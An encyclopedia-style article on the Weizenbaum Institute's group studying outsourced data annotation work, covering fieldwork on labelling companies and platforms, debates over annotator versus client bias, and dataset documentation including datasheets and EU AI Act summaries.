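# The Weizenbaum Institute's research group on data, algorithmic systems and ethics

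## The research group and how training data are produced

The research group "Data, Algorithmic Systems, and Ethics" at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin studies how people and companies produce the data used to train machine learning systems, and how working conditions affect those data. The sociologist and computer scientist Milagros Miceli leads the group. Much of its work comes from a partnership with the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent research organisation that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021.

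The group's main subject is data work. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, define it as the labour of collecting, curating, classifying, labelling and verifying data. The definition covers a doctor who marks up scans for a medical AI system and anyone who solves a website's "are you human?" puzzle, but Miceli and Posada study only the paid work that organisations outsource.

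Much of this work goes into ground-truth data, the labelled examples that developers treat as correct when they train and test a model. Accurate labels matter as much for testing as for training, because if a test image is labelled wrongly, a model that repeats the mistake is marked correct and one that gets the image right is marked wrong.

### The group and its history

Seven universities and research institutes in and around Berlin founded the Weizenbaum Institute in 2017, after their joint proposal won a federal competition to create a German internet institute. This history comes from the Wissenschaftsrat's *Stellungnahme zum Weizenbaum-Institut für die vernetzte Gesellschaft* (2024), an evaluation by Germany's science advisory council. The institute depends on project funding, and at the end of 2022 all 139 people who worked there had fixed-term contracts.

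The group belongs to the institute's research area on digital technology, participation and inequality, and is based at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin). The institute's 2023 annual report (*Jahresbericht 2023*) lists Bettina Berendt as the group's principal investigator and Miceli as its research group lead.

The Weizenbaum Institute's web page for the group, *Data, Algorithmic Systems, and Ethics*, lists two central questions. The first is how data-driven systems can become just, fair, transparent and beneficial to the common good, and what this means for participation and inclusion. The second is how particular industries, institutions and working conditions influence the production of training data and algorithms, and what this implies for inequality. To answer these questions, the researchers combine fieldwork and interviews with modelling and implementation from computer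 science, and with participatory design, in which the people a system affects help shape it.

Miceli's research on data work addresses the question about working conditions, while separate research on algorithms in public services addresses the question about fair systems. In *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* (2022), Scott, Wang, Miceli and colleagues, including Berendt, examined the software that employment offices use on jobseekers and argued for starting from the jobseekers' perspective. By May 2024 the group was also studying impact assessments, in which an organisation works out whom an algorithm might harm. It presented that project as the Critical AI Lab, the name it uses for its social media posts.

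According to the same posts, Miceli's colleagues in the group in early 2024 included a doctoral researcher trained in computer science and philosophy, who audits algorithmic systems, and three student assistants: Camilla Salim Wagner, Laurenz Sachenbacher and Lena Pohlmann. The group also ran a reading group, which in February 2024 discussed an essay by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty on the "myth" of ground truth.

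Wagner and Sachenbacher later worked on the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, the paper on the project's method by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, has seven authors. Wagner and Sachenbacher list the Weizenbaum Institute and TU Berlin as their affiliations, and Miceli lists both of these and DAIR. The other four list only DAIR, so the project can't be credited to the Berlin group alone.

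The group most likely began in the autumn of 2022, though its own page gives no founding date. The institute's set-up phase, which had 21 earlier research groups, ran from September 2017 to September 2022, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *The Research of the Set-up Phase*, and the institute chose new research priorities in 2022. Freie Universität Berlin's *Dynamics of Digital Mobilization* gives 15 September 2022 as the start date of a sister group. On 5 September, Miceli was still a doctoral candidate at TU Berlin and a research associate at the institute, according to a short Lamarr Institute profile, *Miceli, Milagros* (2022).

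Several of the best-known papers are older than the group, which matters for giving credit. Miceli joined the institute around 2018, in a team of computer scientists who worked on tools against bias and ways to explain what models do. She recalled in an interview, the Weizenbaum Institute's *Data workers* (2024), that she was the only sociologist among them. Her 2020 fieldwork study of annotation companies, the May 2022 paper with Julián Posada (then at the University of Toronto) and the paper on employment services all date from her doctoral years. The Data Workers' Inquiry, which opened to the public in July 2024, came after the group was formed.

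The Weizenbaum Institute still lists the group in its website's menu of research groups, for instance on *Stop hitting people with research*, an event page for the winter semester of 2026/27. The organisers of the Data Workers' Inquiry also still describe the project, in *The Team*, as a joint undertaking of DAIR, the Weizenbaum Institute and TU Berlin. Recent press coverage could leave the impression that the group has closed, because *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2 December 2026) credits the project to DAIR alone and introduces Miceli only as research lead at DAIR.

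The menu entry suggests that the institute has not closed the group, though it is little evidence of how active the group is. The group's future is less certain because its term probably ends around October 2027, when the sister group's term ends. The institute is seeking permanent funding for the period after its current phase, according to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Weizenbaum Institute for the Networked Society*.

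### From a client's need to a labelled dataset

Miceli and Posada describe a large e-commerce corporation that wanted software to spot forged identity documents. Its developers needed pictures of real and forged documents, each labeled as genuine or forged. Such a collection is hard to find ready-made, so the corporation ordered one. Miceli and Posada did fieldwork between 2019 and 2021 at three platforms operating in Venezuela and at a company in Buenos Aires that they call Alamo. Alamo is a business process outsourcing (BPO) company, a firm that runs part of another company's operations with its own managed workforce.

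The process starts with a business decision. An engineer at a German computer vision company told Miceli and Posada that his team turns what the customer wants into a list of the labels and the kind of data it needs. The client then writes an instruction document containing the label set, which is the fixed list of categories workers may choose from, and usually definitions, examples and counterexamples. Some of these documents fill a single page, while others, Miceli told the Weizenbaum Institute, run to 90 pages.

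Alamo sometimes receives the instructions as a PDF attached to an email. An area manager passes them to a project manager, who assembles a team and holds a meeting for what the company calls "criteria alignment". The team goes through the client's expectations until everyone understands the categories the same way. The identity-document project got more care than most. The corporation was Alamo's most important client, had ordered many projects over four years, and drafted the instructions with Alamo's managers.

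The workers then made the data by photographing their own identity documents and those of relatives, and by producing altered copies with a different name, address or portrait. Some were uneasy about this. The company had signed a confidentiality agreement, so their managers had to reassure them without revealing the client's plans.

The same workers then labelled the pictures they had made. They marked each one "authentic" or "fake", outlined the part of every fake that they had changed, and recorded the type of change. In most annotation software, workers choose categories from a drop-down menu and cannot add one they think is missing.

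Reviewers and team leaders check the results. If something is unclear, they go back to the instructions or ask the client, and the team revises the data. In this trade, data are good if they match what the client asked for. "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines," the German engineer said. Once the client accepts the dataset, the client's developers can use the labels as ground truth.

### Two ways to outsource the work

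A client that does not want to hire a BPO company can use a platform, a website that distributes small paid data tasks to people who work from home. Miceli dates the model to Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and gave developers a cheap workforce at any hour. The table compares the two routes, based on Miceli and Posada's fieldwork.

| | BPO company | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Team leaders, project managers and quality analysts | Mostly algorithms, with bans for work that fails the client's standard |
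| Pay | At Alamo, a regular salary: $1.70 an hour in 2019, the legal minimum in Argentina | A rate per task; Venezuelan workers averaged about $20 a week |
| Price to the client | Significantly higher per piece | Lower per piece |
| Contact with the client | Direct for managers; workers' concerns hardly ever reach the client | Written instructions, with no way for workers to send feedback |

Many machine learning companies pay more to use a specialised firm, where they can talk to a person, because they expect better data. Platforms are cheaper, partly because they move risk onto workers. Miceli told the Weizenbaum Institute that on some platforms a client can reject a whole batch of finished tasks, pay nothing and keep the data.

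In practice the routes overlap. Tasksource, a platform that supplies images for self-driving cars, employed coaches to explain the instructions, much as a BPO company would, but workers received no pay for the week-long course. BPO companies don't automatically offer a salary either. Alamo's data workers became permanent staff rather than contractors because they organised and demanded it.

Alamo also practises impact sourcing, a form of outsourcing that deliberately hires people from poor or marginalised groups to give them a chance in the labour market and to sell services at lower prices. Alamo employed around 400 young people from slums in and around Buenos Aires. A project manager explained that if a candidate seemed able to find work elsewhere, the company would rather hire another person.

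Nobody has a reliable count of data workers. In the same interview, Miceli cited a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million. That estimate covers all online gig workers, including translators and designers, so it is a poor guide to the number of data workers.

### Four kinds of task

Miceli and Posada sort the tasks into four types, using a scheme by the sociologist Paola Tubaro and colleagues.

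*Data generation* means collecting data from the worker's own surroundings. One task offered $2.50 for a photograph of the worker's glasses prescription. Tasks like this paid better than most, and for the workers the pay outweighed any worry about privacy. Data generation has since spread to new uses. Dachwitz mentions Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile who films her housework so that developers can train robots on the footage.

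*Annotation*, the most common type, means attaching labels from a predefined set to data. On Tasksource, workers divided street scenes into regions and gave each region a class, such as "police car" or "ambulance". One image could take about an hour, and this work paid more than sorting whole pictures into categories.

In *algorithmic verification*, workers check a model's output. Alamo's staff reviewed posts that the e-commerce corporation's moderation algorithm had flagged as inappropriate and confirmed or corrected each decision. On Clickrating, a platform that recruits raters for a search engine, workers compared two lists of search suggestions and picked the better one.

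In *AI impersonation*, a person does work that the user believes a machine is doing. Miceli and Posada found only one case. A large social media company had workers on Clickrating pose as an assistant in three-hour sessions and answer users from a prepared list of facts. If the list held no answer, the workers had to apologise and offer another fact. Later accounts suggest that the practice has become more common, or at least more visible. The Data Workers' Inquiry has published a report by Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan labour organiser who has impersonated AI chat companions.

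In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), Posada, now at Yale, discusses his book, which argues that gig-style terms of work are spreading even to doctors and lawyers. When the workers are more qualified, one party still writes the instructions and decides what counts as a correct answer, while another does the work.

This arrangement has led to three disputes. Many computer scientists attribute flawed labels to annotators' personal bias, while Miceli and her co-authors attribute them mainly to the categories and instructions that clients impose. People who document datasets disagree about whether to describe only the finished data or also record who produced them, on whose orders and under what conditions. Supporters of impact sourcing see it as a way into decent work for people whom other employers turn away, but critics doubt that outsourced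 data work can be fair while it depends on workers who have no better option.

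## Do flawed labels come from annotators or from clients?

Researchers who study crowdsourcing have mostly looked for the cause of bad labels in the annotators who chose them. Christoph Hube, Besnik Fetahu and Ujwal Gadiraju argued in 2019 that workers with extreme opinions can skew the data, especially in tasks that ask them to detect opinions or judge sentiment. Hiring more annotators doesn't necessarily help, because a majority vote cancels out individual quirks but preserves errors that most of the workforce shares, and makes them look like consensus. Treating the problem as personal bias is also practical, because researchers can compare workers' labels with their opinions, estimate the distortion and correct it without first reforming the outsourcing industry.

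Other researchers would keep much of what this correction removes. Platforms treat annotators as interchangeable, but *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) argues that identity and experience affect how people apply what they know. When annotators label hate speech, their values end up in the model whether or not anyone recorded them. Disagreement can also reveal a badly designed task. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that annotators often disagree because the people who wrote the categories missed something, particularly in tasks that require cultural knowledge. A member of a group may recognise an insult that outsiders miss, and a majority vote would discard that person's answer.

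In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2022), Miceli, Posada and Yang argue that talking about bias hides a question about power. "Studying up" is the anthropologist Laura Nader's term for research on elites. Their opening example is Facebook's "real name" policy. In 2015 the company's software failed to recognise the names of hundreds of Indigenous North American users as real and cancelled their accounts. An engineer who blames biased data would add more Indigenous names to the training set. Miceli and her co-authors ask who gets to decide what a real name is, and whether Facebook needs the policy at all.

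They find three assumptions in the research on worker bias: that data have a true value from which bias departs, that workers have enough freedom for their own views to affect the labels, and that any use of their own judgement harms the data. Bias researchers could give up most of these assumptions. They could study bias without an absolute truth, as long as the task has an agreed definition from which some workers systematically depart. The assumption about workers' freedom is harder to give up, because if workers have none, there is little personal bias to correct and little background knowledge to preserve. Fieldwork can at least begin to check how much freedom workers have.

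### Labelling with and without the client's categories

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang did fieldwork in June and July 2019 at two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. Their 24 interviews also included managers of companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff at a computer vision company in Berlin.

In one of the Sofia projects, the client wanted to build facial recognition for mobile phones, and its instructions fitted into a short email. Annotators had to draw a box around each face, mark it as male or female, put it in one of four age bands (0–2, 2–16, 16–65 and over 65) and choose an ethnicity: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list had no separate label for people from the Middle East, though about 98% of the company's workers were refugees from there.

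The researcher on site found these judgements difficult and kept asking how anybody could tell from a photo that a person was over 65. The question puzzled Ali, the annotator who ran the project. He zoomed in on the area around a person's eyes and said everything was clear. None of the annotators had come to him with a question, so he found this project easier to manage than others. Eva, the company's founder, considered it one of her more controversial projects, but she doubted that clients would spend time or money on questions of bias. If the team was unsure about a label, it would ask the client and accept the answer.

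In Buenos Aires, the researchers watched a team that had no label set and had to invent its own categories. A large local corporation was trying out several annotation companies and wanted them to count and classify the vehicles in camera footage of a petrol station. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst looked at an hour of video together and agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. They soon added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks. They had to consider whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category.

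The team tried to answer such questions by guessing what the client would value. Miceli and Posada later described what appears to be the same project, and added that the client wanted labels in "neutral Spanish", so the workers debated which of their everyday words for vehicles would sound too Argentine.

This is the study's most revealing case because the client influenced the categories without specifying any. The company was competing for a contract, though, and any supplier in that position tries to work out what the buyer wants. The workers may have set aside firm views of their own about SUVs.

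The company's structure encouraged the same habit on ordinary projects. An annotator with a question goes to a reviewer, who may pass it up to the team leader, then quality assurance, and finally the client. Pay, status and authority over the meaning of the data rise with each step. At both companies, workers sent questions upwards more often than they settled them among themselves. Elisabeth, a reviewer, remembered being certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along. Because so many people are involved and there is no record of who decided what, it is hard to hold anybody responsible for a label.

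Miceli and colleagues explain this deference with symbolic power, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the authority to impose classifications that then seem natural. It depends on people accepting the authority as legitimate and not noticing that the classification could have been different. In the researchers' view, the Sofia annotators met both conditions, since they trusted the client to know best and took the ethnic labels for plain description. Bourdieu calls such classifications arbitrary, meaning that they serve somebody's interests and don't follow from nature. They can also change a lot. The US census had three racial categories in 1790 and fifteen in 2020, as Miceli and Posada point out in a summary of their work.

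### Why workers apply labels they disagree with

Symbolic power can't be the whole explanation, because many workers see that the labels are somebody else's. Miceli and Posada met such workers on platforms in Venezuela. Their study draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, 41 of them with data workers, six with managers and eight with people who order data. They call the arrangement they found the data-production dispositif. Michel Foucault used "dispositif" for a network of ideas, practices and objects through which power operates, such as a prison. In data production, these are the written instructions, the way people work under particular social conditions, and the tools that enforce the instructions.

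One set of instructions told workers to sort faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, or Ambiguous, and to choose "Ambiguous" only if they could not identify the person's race. Many of the Latin American workers thought these categories made no sense, because a US company had designed them with little regard for how race works in their region. Instructions on hate speech covered attacks based on a "protected attribute", and the clients took their list of attributes from US law, which does not protect economic class. Gonzalo, who worked on the platform Workerhub, said that a sentence like "kick the latinos out" would not count as hateful under the client's rules, although a Latino would read it differently.

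Gonzalo and his colleagues complied because they needed the money. Venezuelan platform workers earned 15 to 60 dollars a week when, by their account, the minimum wage was worth about one dollar a month. Melba, a retired woman described in *Studying Up*, said her pension, also about one dollar a month, would not buy half a dozen eggs. Another worker, Olivia, paid for her insulin with her earnings from the platform Tasksource.

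Workers could also lose money they had already earned. The platforms paid out only after a worker had reached a minimum of 5 to 12 dollars, and anyone they banned before then got nothing. Juan had a high accuracy score when he lost access to his account, and he never learned why. He opened another one with the same email address and worked for a week before the platform banned him again without paying.

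The software makes this threat part of workers' daily routine. Platforms show workers the same item twice to see whether they repeat their answer. They also check answers against existing labels and against other workers' answers, treating the most common answer as correct. Workers respond by writing guides for one another in Spanish, many of which help them stay close to the majority. Developers often take agreement between annotators as a sign that the labels are reliable, but it is much weaker evidence if the annotators have been trying to match one another to avoid a ban.

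### Does the fieldwork support the claim about power?

The two studies document in detail who writes the categories, who corrects whom and who gives in. They don't measure how much of the variation in labels comes from instructions and how much from annotators. To measure that, the researchers would have needed different people to label the same items under different instructions.

Some of the group's own evidence suggests that annotators do use their own judgement. Gonzalo said the examples in his instructions were much simpler than the posts he had to label, so he interpreted the context himself. The client exercised its power afterwards by marking answers wrong. Eva held meetings to align her annotators because two people could otherwise interpret the same picture differently. Companies wouldn't pay for such meetings if workers had no views that could affect the data.

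The choice of companies also favoured the argument. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang picked firms with clear hierarchies and vulnerable workers, partly because they expected tensions over power to be more prominent there. The 2022 study does not independently confirm the earlier one, because it reuses some of the 2019 material, including the same passage from an interview with Eva.

A more serious problem is how the researchers interpret agreement. They see obedience when a worker objects to a label but applies it anyway, and if a worker finds the label obvious, as Ali did, they take it as a sign that the client's view has come to seem natural. It is hard to imagine an answer from Ali that would have counted against their interpretation. His answers may also be a poor guide to what he thought. The interviews in Sofia were in English, which most of the annotators spoke at a low to medium level,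 and the researchers acknowledge that some oversimplified their answers.

Miceli and her co-authors could reply that variation is the wrong thing to measure. If a client makes every annotator choose from the same seven ethnicities, the list causes no disagreement between them, but it limits what a model can learn from their labels. A statistical study of disagreement would miss this influence.

This argument is a convincing defence of the claim about label sets. Even an annotator in Sofia with no prejudices could not have used a category that the client had left out. The argument is weaker support for the broader claim that clients shape data *more* than workers do, because that requires a comparison, and people can apply the same label set in very different ways. The 2020 paper is more cautious, calling the power relations in datasets "as problematic as" individual subjectivity.

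### What annotators add when instructions leave room

There is good evidence that annotators' backgrounds affect their labels, even inside outsourcing companies. In *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelancers and outsourcing company employees who collected and labelled images by identity concepts, such as demographic categories or items of clothing. The workers' social position influenced their decisions in both collection and labelling. Social biases entered the data when the client's instructions did not explicitly address differences in perspective.

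This counts against any version of the power argument in which workers merely carry out orders. It also makes the client partly responsible for what looks like worker bias, because the client chose what to leave out of the instructions. Workers' backgrounds probably matter most where instructions are vague and least where a client specifies everything and checks every answer. Like the Berlin group's research, the study is qualitative and cannot measure how large either influence is.

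Members of the group later co-authored *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (2025), an ethnography of AI trainers in China and the harm they suffer in trying to reach the extreme precision that clients demand. It extends the argument to another country and labour market. But demanding precision does not by itself clarify a vague category, and workers still have to decide the doubtful cases.

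Gao and colleagues instead let annotators change the categories. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries helped them build a dataset of news reports on gender-related violence, with labels for good and harmful reporting. The participants had expertise in journalism or gender-related issues. The researchers drafted a first set of labels from existing guidelines, and 50 participants tried it out at an online workshop in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

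The participants added new labels, including for grammar that plays down the perpetrator's responsibility. They also found that some of the draft did not work in translation. The English version gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, but in Spanish this became *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse the killing of women. Participants could not agree on whether a report should give the exact location of a crime, because practice differs between countries.

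The researchers therefore held separate workshops in Spanish, with 31 participants, and in English, with 14. They paid participants 60 dollars for a preparatory meeting and the workshop, or 100 dollars if they also led a discussion group. Afterwards, 28 people labelled articles on their own, an average of about 15 each, for 40 dollars plus extra for larger amounts of work.

These workshops give some support to both critiques of bias correction. Participants from different places noticed different faults, and they could add what they knew to the dataset because they had the authority to change the labels. It is unknown whether this also leads to better models. Gao and colleagues had no comparison group working under ordinary conditions. Their participants had also chosen a subject they cared about, and a platform worker with an hour of street scenes to label may have less to add.

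### Feedback for language models

The group did its main fieldwork from 2019 to 2021, when most of the tasks it examined came with a fixed list of answers. Developers of language models now also pay people to rate or rank a model's responses, and use the ratings to train the model. According to Sixth Tone, annotators in China score conversations by whether the responses fit human values and social judgement.

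Ratings of this kind probably leave more room for personal views than the face project did, because deciding which of two answers is more considerate is harder to reduce to a rule than drawing a box. But the client still writes the criteria and decides whose ratings to keep. Data workers are also still closely supervised. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency GIZ that draws on more than 35 expert interviews, describes digital workplaces where they are measured and observed while they work.

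Workers' dependence may have changed more. A doctor who takes on the kind of gig work that Posada's book describes is usually free to object to a client's criteria, or to leave. If workers obey because they are dependent, highly qualified raters should challenge instructions more often than the Venezuelan workers did, but the fieldwork can't show whether they do.

An experiment could test whether flawed labels come from annotators or from clients. Researchers would recruit raters from several countries and first ask each to describe in their own words what, if anything, was wrong with a sample of model responses. They would then randomly assign each rater a US definition of hate speech, a locally written definition or no definition. They would also randomize pay, offering some raters a guaranteed fee and others a bonus that depends on matching the client's answers. All the raters would then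 judge the same full set of responses for hateful content.

If personal bias is the main cause of flawed labels, differences between raters should persist whatever the instructions and the pay. If Miceli and her co-authors are right, ratings should follow the definition, and raters from different countries should give more similar ratings when money depends on it. The initial descriptions would make agreement easier to interpret, because a rater who shares the client's view before reading the instructions can't have got it from them.

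The result would depend partly on which definitions and raters the researchers chose. Two nearly identical definitions would make the client's wording look unimportant, and a group of similar raters would make personal background look unimportant. Researchers would therefore need instructions and workers from real projects, which are hard to get. In another of the Sofia projects, which involved photos of damaged cars, the client asked Miceli, Schuessler and Yang not to publish its labels because it considered them a strategic advantage.

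## What should dataset documentation record, and for whom?

If clients shape training data through their instructions, anyone who reuses the data needs to know those instructions. In 2018 machine learning had no standard way to pass on such information, and *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed one. Gebru later founded DAIR, so the people who disagree over what to document are largely allies.

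### The case for a standard form

Manufacturers of electronic components supply each one with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues wanted the creators of every dataset to do the same. Their form has seven groups of questions: why the dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what people should and shouldn't use it for, how they will distribute it, and who will maintain it. They tested the questions with product teams at two US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the form.

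The form mainly helps people who didn't help make the data. A developer choosing between two datasets of faces can compare answers to the same questions and may rule one out before training anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations register a training dataset only if it has a datasheet, partly so that the next user doesn't have to reconstruct earlier decisions.

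Gebru and colleagues concede that filling in a datasheet always takes time. It is still far less work than tracing a dataset's history afterwards, because the people who made the data already know most of the answers. Miceli and her co-authors call such forms checklists. Gebru and colleagues reject using their questions as a checklist and oppose automating the answers, because they want creators to think about their choices while they can still change them.

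### Recording how the data were produced

Some datasheet questions concern labour, such as who created the dataset, on whose behalf, and what the people who collected it earned. In *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) consider these questions useful but insufficient. A creator can state that a dataset sorts people by race without explaining who chose the categories or why. The researchers compared six earlier examples of dataset documentation, three of which covered workers' pay. The hierarchy in which people worked, the procedures for settling disagreements and the reasons behind the label set each appeared in only one.

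In the 2020 study of the companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia, Miceli and colleagues had already suggested four questions to add:

- Whose product do the labels serve, and how?
- Whose reasoning lies behind the categories?
- Who settled disagreements during annotation?
- Who decided whether a label was correct?

They also wanted clients to keep the instructions they issued, explain their choice of annotation software, and record how they dealt with ambiguous images. They argued that annotators shouldn't have to do all the documenting, since the work starts with the client's instructions.

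A project at the Sofia company, which the researchers call Action Data, shows the difference. A Spanish client sent the company photographs of damaged cars, a PDF of instructions and its own annotation software. Annotators picked the damaged part from a sidebar, drew a polygon around the damage, and classified its type and severity. Five of them worked remotely. Ali briefed them, translated the instructions into Arabic for some, and answered their questions on Slack. If he was unhappy with the polygons, he called people into the office.

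Nobody on the team knew exactly what the labels were for. Eva, the founder, believed the client was building an app for reporting damage to insurers. Ali had not asked, because the instructions contained everything he needed for the task. Since the client kept the details of the labels confidential, the table can show only the kind of information each document would hold.

| | In a datasheet | Added by a production record |
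|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The task the client had in mind, and uses to avoid | What the annotators knew about it |
| Labels | A description of the damage types and severity levels | Who set the boundary between levels, why, and any later changes |
| Doubtful cases | Known errors and noise | Questions on Slack, the answers, and who had the final say |
| Labour | Who collected the data and what they earned | Who labelled the data, the rate per picture, the time each took and the deadlines |

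The row on labour shows a gap in the datasheet. The question about pay is in the section on collecting data, while the section on labelling covers the method, the raw data and the software. Because the client had supplied the photographs, it could answer every question literally without mentioning Action Data's annotators.

Suppose the finished model rated serious dents as minor. A datasheet could show an investigator which severity levels the client used. A production record could also show whether the mistake came from the client's definition or from an answer Ali had given on Slack. If it came from Ali's answer, it might affect only the pictures labelled afterwards, rather than the whole dataset as a bad definition would.

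### Why companies keep few such records

The 2021 study combined the 2019 fieldwork with 30 interviews. Sixteen were in-depth interviews at the two companies, and the other 14 were with experts, including managers in Kenya, India and Iraq and computer vision practitioners in Germany, Spain and the United States. Miceli and colleagues found four obstacles to documentation.

Dataset production involves several organisations with unequal power, and the client largely decides what they record. Anna, an intern who was auditing Action Data, said the company would document its work more openly if customers demanded it, but she had never heard of a customer doing so.

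These organisations also want records for different reasons. Outsourcing companies want to keep know-how when workers leave and to prove that they followed instructions. They have little reason to describe a dataset for the public, because they rarely release one.

Many people see documentation as a burden on top of their real work, and the computer vision companies were the least willing to do it. Nati, an analyst at the Buenos Aires company Alamo, described short projects in which documentation takes up 20 of the 80 hours a client buys.

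Even when documents exist, they can be hard to find or understand. Alamo had written the same objectives into three documents. One person at Action Data had heard many complaints that workers didn't read the training material, but many of the workers spoke little English.

As a remedy, the researchers propose reflexivity, a term they take from Bourdieu. Miceli and colleagues mean that everyone involved in data production should jointly examine their social positions, the assumptions of their field, and experts' tendency to see themselves as outside observers of data they help to make. The everyday sense of the term is narrower, suggesting that people examine their own biases. In the car project, the client and the annotators might have discussed whether a photograph can show how severe damage is, and whether a refugee paid per picture could safely say that it can't.

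This is a lot to expect of companies that say they have no time for documentation. The researchers see regulation as one possible incentive, but they warn that if a law requires only documents, companies may complete the paperwork without any reflection.

### What workers wanted from the documents

For *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) worked with Alamo and Action Data for two and a half years to find out what data workers needed. They drew on 33 interviews, some from the 2019 fieldwork, and held five online co-design workshops in October and November 2021. By then Action Data was sending 90% of its projects to workers in Syria, whom a partner organisation recruited.

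Managers had designed the prototypes that the workshops examined. Alamo had built a wiki with pages on each project's objective, team, tools and performance measures. Action Data had three forms: a "Scope of Work" that set out tasks, deadlines and payment, a dataset description that clients could publish, and a "Post Mortem" that listed problems after a project ended.

Neither system was much use to workers. Some at Alamo didn't know they could look up other projects in the wiki, and managers restricted access because clients wanted confidentiality. Action Data wrote its forms in English for managers and clients.

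A role-play showed that clients can overlook information that matters to annotators. Three researchers at a Nordic university had ordered labels for thermal video of a harbour, to train a system that raises an alarm if someone falls into the water. Playing the part of annotators, they wrote down what they would need to know, such as the categories, the difficult cases and the required precision. The real annotators added how much they would earn and whether the data could harm the people shown or the people labelling it.

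Pay was the most urgent concern for Action Data's workers, because managers divided each project's fee equally among the team, regardless of how much work each person had done. Alamo's workers had fixed salaries and cared more about clients' quality standards, which affected their performance reviews.

Workers at both companies wanted to know who the client was, where the data came from and what product it would train. They also asked for a history of changes to the instructions and a way to send comments back to the client. Action Data's workers suggested a difficulty rating for each task, a warning before violent material, and a written promise that clients would not use sensitive data to cause harm. Workers favoured checklists and multiple-choice questions for entering this information, a simpler format than a datasheet, whose questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers.

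Miceli and colleagues describe such a record as a boundary object, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star's term for something that different groups can use in different ways without it losing its identity. Their example is a city map, in which a botanist looks for gardens and an official for district borders. An annotator could use a production record to understand a task, a manager to train new staff, and a later user to judge the data. The groups don't have to agree, so the record can preserve their disagreements.

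The researchers don't settle which part of a production record should stay the same across projects. If every company adapts the document to its own needs, a developer can no longer compare two datasets. A short set of compulsory questions, with a fuller record for each project, would keep most of the benefits of both approaches.

### Who pays, and who can use the records

Alamo's own staff did most of the extra work. Some clients read the wikis, corrected them and shared them internally, and the largest kept adding requirements. Sole, a team leader, began to wonder who she was doing the work for. The researchers argue that companies benefit too, because they lose less knowledge and can settle disputes more easily. That is plausible when a client returns every month, but it doesn't help with Nati's 80-hour project unless the client pays for the 20 hours.

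Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold a record from the public than from the workers. The annotators who labeled the damaged cars already saw every label. Telling them the purpose would have revealed more, but a confidentiality agreement could protect that information.

Companies can also use records to surveil workers. Alamo recorded who had made each mistake, even when colleagues fixed it before the client noticed, and its quality department published the figures on a company-wide scoreboard. Workers asked for a history of changes, but this would also include names, so a manager could use it in the same way. Action Data's Scope of Work helps the company resist clients who add demands later. It could also protect annotators if they could read it and hold the company to it. Annotators wanted documents to state what a project paid but keep each person's earnings private.

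The hardest objection is that a record changes nothing if its readers have no power to act on it. Miceli and colleagues argue that writing down pay and conditions opens them to challenge, but their fieldwork gives this only modest support. On the last day with Action Data, the Syrian workers met without managers or clients and talked mostly about earning a living wage. The researchers then helped arrange talks with the company, but they report no pay rise. Alamo's managers declined a session for workers alone, citing scheduling problems, and repeatedly refused to invite a client. Both companies changed their documents after feedback from the researchers, but Alamo's wikis, which were supposed to help workers learn, gradually shifted towards what clients wanted to see. The study did not test whether better records lead to better labels.

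### Adoption and EU law

Datasheets have spread widely, at least in research. Microsoft, Google and IBM piloted them early on, and by 2022 several machine learning conferences required one with each new dataset. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the original paper has more than 2,000 citations. Documentation is less consistent in everyday practice. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite an analysis of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which found that only 44.2% of the models there had a model card. A model card is the equivalent of a datasheet for a finished model. Production records have not been adopted as widely, and the evidence of their use comes mainly from the companies that took part in the research.

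The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. They must follow a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement took effect in August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five summaries, none from a major provider.

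The template has no question about who labelled the data, what instructions they followed or what they earned. Datasets that people labelled for the provider appear only as an example under "Other sources of data", where a provider ticks yes or no and adds a description in its own words. The European Commission says the summary should help copyright holders, people whose personal data companies use, consumers and researchers, but does not mention data workers. It also deliberately protects the details of how providers curate their data. The rule does not cover specialised systems such as a car-damage classifier. A company that paid thousands of people to rate a chatbot's answers would have to mention this source of data, but could probably do so in a short paragraph that left out the workers' instructions and pay.

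## Can outsourced data work be fair, and who should investigate it?

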